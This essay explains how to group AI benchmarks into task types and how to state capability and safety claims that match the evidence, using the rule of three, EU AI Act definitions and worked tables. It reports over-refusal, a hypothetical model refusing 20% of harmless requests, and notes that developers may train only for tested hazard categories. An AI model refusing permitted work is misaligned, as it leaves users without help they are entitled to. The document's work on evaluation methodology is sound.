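Drafting the types before looking at the scores helps evaluators avoid mistaking chance for real overlap between types. Eleven draft types make 55 pairs, and if all of them were unrelated, about three pairs would still pass the usual 5% significance test. An evaluator who predicted that a particular pair would overlap therefore has better evidence than one who found the overlap by searching through the pairs.

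### One suite from start to finish

The suite in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is a useful example because it covers both capability and safety and its item-level results are public. Its 56 benchmarks are grouped under eleven labels, four for capability (17 benchmarks) and seven for safety (39 benchmarks). Suppose a developer has run its model on all 56 and wants to claim that the model is capable and safe in eleven areas.

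Stating which tasks the claim covers narrows it. The researchers left out benchmarks that need several turns of conversation, human graders or a non-Latin alphabet, so the claim can cover only single-turn, automatically scored tasks in a Latin alphabet. It can't cover work as an agent, for example.

The eleven labels can serve as a first draft of the types, but an evaluator who reads the items will find reasons to doubt some of them. One question in BBQ, the social bias benchmark, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. An evaluator could therefore predict, before seeing any scores, that accuracy on BBQ will correlate with reasoning scores.

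The researchers also dropped eight benchmarks because of noise or saturation. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. On the other four, model rankings agreed poorly with those on HELM, the public leaderboard, probably because of the answer format. The average rank correlation was 0.25 for those four and 0.74 for the other ten benchmarks that the two sources share. Only three models appear in both sources, so the figure for any single benchmark is very crude.

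That leaves 48 benchmarks for checking the draft. The saturated ones aren't useful for grouping, but the evaluator should still report the failure rate on any that test a hazard.

The item-level check asks how much better two separate traits predict results on a pair of benchmarks than one shared trait does.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
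| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating a knowledge benchmark from a reasoning benchmark helps less than separating two reasoning benchmarks, so knowledge and reasoning don't count as two distinct types for these models. Summarization was the only capability label that was clearly distinct. Refusal and over-refusal need separate scores, even though a single strictness trait with opposite effects on the two could explain the large gain from separating them.

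The prediction about BBQ can be tested too. The average absolute correlation between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy does belong closer to reasoning. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers publish when they release a commercial model.

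The researchers got a similar result, 0.14, when they moved the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark from bias to knowledge. In this benchmark, models predict whether a person with a given age, education, race and gender earns more than $50,000 a year, and they lose points if their predictions differ between groups. More knowledge of real income gaps may therefore lower a model's score. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers got the idea from the same table of correlations they used to test it, so the result needs checking on new models.

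They also repeated their analyses on 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 from after, and the findings held in both groups. Any evaluator with a few dozen models could do the same check with little extra work.

The study includes no transfer tests, which would be needed to claim that better reasoning will bring better knowledge. Practice at logic puzzles is unlikely to teach a model chemical facts it has never seen, however closely reasoning and knowledge scores agree across models. A claim about how current models rank doesn't need transfer tests.

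The developer's report could then look like this.

| Draft label | What to report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, reasoning, comprehension | One combined score for ranking, with the separate scores beside it |
| Summarization | Its own score |
| Refusal, over-refusal | Two scores, side by side |
| Bias | BBQ accuracy next to reasoning, and each other benchmark by itself |
| Safety detection | Each benchmark by itself, because they agree weakly |
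| Ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior | Separate scores, with a note on how closely each follows capability |
| Outside the suite | Agents, long conversations, other alphabets, work that needs human judgment |

The four capability labels reduce to two types for ranking. The safety labels don't reduce to a specific number, since some contain benchmarks with conflicting results and others overlap with capability. The developer can publish the table, but it can't honestly claim to cover eleven areas.

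### When to merge two types

When ranking models, an evaluator can merge two task types if their correlation stays high after correcting for noise, both overall and within groups of similar models. A wrong merge usually does little harm, because it moves some models only a few places up or down.

A high correlation isn't enough to support a forecast. Two skills may have improved together only because developers trained for both, and their scores may later diverge. A better test is to hide a whole type, predict newer models' scores on it from the remaining types, and measure the errors. Hiding random items is too easy a test, because the evaluator can predict scores on a hidden arithmetic problem from the remaining arithmetic problems. If the forecast is about the effects of further training, the evaluator also needs a transfer test.

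When safety matters, two task types can rank models identically and still need different standards. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises into species, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may want 99% or more. Even if scores on the two tests had a correlation of 1, the mushroom eater would learn very little from their average.

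| Pair | To rank current models | To forecast new work | To rule out hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery and bank word problems | Merge | Merge if training transfers | Merge unless the mistakes have different costs |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Merge | Keep apart without a transfer test | Keep apart |
| Two categories of harmful request | Merge if they agree closely | Keep apart if developers can train for one alone | Keep apart |

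An evaluator should test eighteen hazard categories separately because the model could fail in any of them. If the model passes them all, the evaluator should not describe this as eighteen strengths, since a single habit of refusing could be enough to pass every category.

### Why correlated hazards still need their own tests

A correlation that is excellent for ranking can be useless for ruling something out. Suppose failure rates in two hazard categories correlate at 0.95 across models, and each has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An evaluator who tests only the first category and predicts the second will typically be wrong by

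$$5 \times \sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 1.6$$

percentage points. That hardly affects a ranking of models whose failure rates range from 0% to 20%. But if the developer has promised a failure rate below 0.1%, the error is sixteen times the promised limit.

The correlation can also change in the next model, as the reversal between MATH and MuSR in different groups of models shows. Relying on a correlation may also weaken it, because developers who know that evaluators test only one of two categories have a reason to train for that one. The untested category can then fall behind without anyone noticing.

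People who want to misuse a model also choose where to attack. If a model fails 50% of the time in one category out of twenty and never in the others, its average failure rate is 2.5%, but someone who wants help with that one kind of harm will succeed half the time.

The main argument for merging categories is that it reduces the number of tests needed. Running 3,000 tests in each of eighteen categories takes 54,000 tests, which is feasible for short prompts with an automatic grader but not for long agent tasks that experts have to read. A reasonable compromise is to run about 60 random tests in every category and thousands in the few where a failure would do the most damage. If a model passes all 60, its failure rate in that category is probably below 5%. This is a weak assurance, but 60 tests would usually expose a category that the developer had forgotten.

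### The rule of three

These numbers come from a short calculation. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of all possible tests of one type, the chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Under other conditions, the same number of tests can support only much weaker conclusions.

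| Result of 3,000 tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures, one type, independent random tests | 0.1% |
| One failure | 0.16% |
| No failures, but the grader notices only half of them | 0.2% |
| No failures, 300 tests in each of ten types | 1% for any one type |
| The same, with all ten bounds holding at once | 1.8% for each type |
| No failures, but only 30 different prompts, each in 100 near-identical versions | About 10% |
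| A type with no tests | No bound |

The last row matters most for claims of breadth. If an untested type makes up 1% of user requests and the model fails on it every time, at least 1% of all requests will fail. That is ten times the bound for the tested type, and running more tests of the tested type would never reveal these failures.

Even for the tested type, a bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures per million requests. The bound also applies only if users' requests resemble the random tests, which is a poor assumption about attackers. At a true rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 3,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

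### How people claim generality in practice

Raji and colleagues made the complaint about breadth in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to hold everything in the world but has oddly chosen rooms, including one for carrots.

Raji and colleagues' main example from language research is GLUE, a suite meant to test general understanding of English. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Four of the eight tasks Raji and colleagues list are inference tasks, which typically ask whether one sentence follows from another. When its model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, Microsoft nevertheless called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

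Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure general ability, however many tasks it includes, and that benchmarks should test specific, well-defined tasks. The first claim now looks too strong, because ADeLe's ratings predicted success on entirely new benchmarks fairly well, so a finite set of tests can provide some information about performance on tasks outside it. Their criticism of how designers choose tasks has held up better.

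*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, gives an idea of how common such problems are. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Around 61% had a target described as a combination of several abilities, which the review recommends measuring separately. Only 53% came with any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

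Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how a sound benchmark can lead to an inflated claim. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. The claim becomes inflated when people use a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, which would need a separate argument.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 explicitly specify which risks they cover. Readers of the other 138 (66%) can't easily tell which hazards remain untested, so they can't tell where a bound from the rule of three would apply. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks test only single exchanges, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

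Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of requests for hateful content and 2.2% of those about self-harm. In a large collection of real chats, requests for hateful content made up 1.4 of every 1,000 requests, and those about self-harm made up 0.5. The estimated exposure is therefore about 7 failures involving hateful content and 1 involving self-harm per 100,000 requests of all kinds. This method is useful for estimating everyday exposure, but it would make a rare and catastrophic hazard look negligible unless the evaluator also accounted for severity.

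### "A wide range of distinct tasks" in European law

How task types are counted matters legally in the European Union. The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition includes no rule for telling two tasks apart, so a program that transcribes speech in fifty languages could count as doing one task or fifty.

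The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible and use the amount of training computation instead. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

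The Commission calls this an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats that the threshold is not an absolute rule and that the guidelines are not legally binding. The wording quoted here comes from the 2025 guidelines. The EU has since amended the Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

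A small company can check a computation threshold without running any tests. But computation is closer to a measure of a model's strength than of how many different things it can do. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later, and researchers have proposed ways to do so.

*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* would use ADeLe to rate models in four domains and combine the results into one measure of generality. The domains are attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an external study for the Commission's research service that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Rating task demands is closer to the legal wording than counting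 computation, but the four domains would leave out abilities such as spatial reasoning and modeling other minds.

Another proposal, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would use principal components of benchmark scores to identify the most capable models, which have extra duties under the Act. Using a dominant component is sensible there because the aim is to judge how capable a model is, but it would not help decide whether a model's tasks are distinct.

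### Tasks that a program can check

Suites that cover many topics may still test only one kind of work. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching to a correct answer for at least some of their scoring, and 13% used human ratings. The suite of 56 benchmarks excluded anything that needed human graders. Mathematics, law and medicine can all appear in such suites as questions with a known answer, although much of the work in these fields has no known answer.

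Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this difference is becoming more important because of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

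One experiment with research papers is limited evidence for a general divide, and the researchers who ran it plan to repeat it as models improve. But it is a good reason for evaluators to record whether a program can check each task, alongside the task's topic. If a program can check every task in a suite, evaluators should state that in the claim. If a suite includes some tasks that a program can check and some that it can't, they should report results for the two kinds separately, at least until someone has shown that results on one kind predict results on the other for current models.

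### Claims that match the evidence

The capability example uses the table of twenty benchmarks that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 3. The first inflated claim below is close to the company's wording, and the other two are invented.

| Inflated claim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro can solve complex problems across a vast array of topics. | Gemini 3 Pro had the highest or joint highest score of four models on 19 of the 20 benchmarks in Google DeepMind's table. |
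| It leads in nineteen different abilities. | Several of the benchmarks rank the four models in the same order, and four models are too few to show how many abilities the table measures. |
| It will do equally well on unfamiliar work. | The table doesn't test whether these scores predict performance on other kinds of work. |

In a safety evaluation, suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 short requests, 300 from each of ten hazard categories, but refuses 40 of 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

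| Inflated claim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The model is safe across ten categories of harm. | The model gave no harmful answers to 300 single-turn requests in each of ten named categories. |
| The probability of a harmful answer is zero. | The observed frequency was zero. If the requests were independent and typical of their categories, the failure rate in any one category is below 1% with 95% confidence. |
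| Ten separate tests confirm its good judgment. | The ten results may reflect a single tendency to refuse. The model also refused 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. |
| It is ready for use as an agent. | The suite did not include agent tasks, long conversations or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. |

Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" in place of "probability", which readers can easily take as a prediction about real use.

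The supported claims are longer, but a developer can still write a short headline. "Top score on 19 of 20 benchmarks" is about as short as "a vast array of topics", and readers can check it. Safety claims also need to name the exact model version, because a bound from 3,000 tests of one version does not automatically apply to the next.
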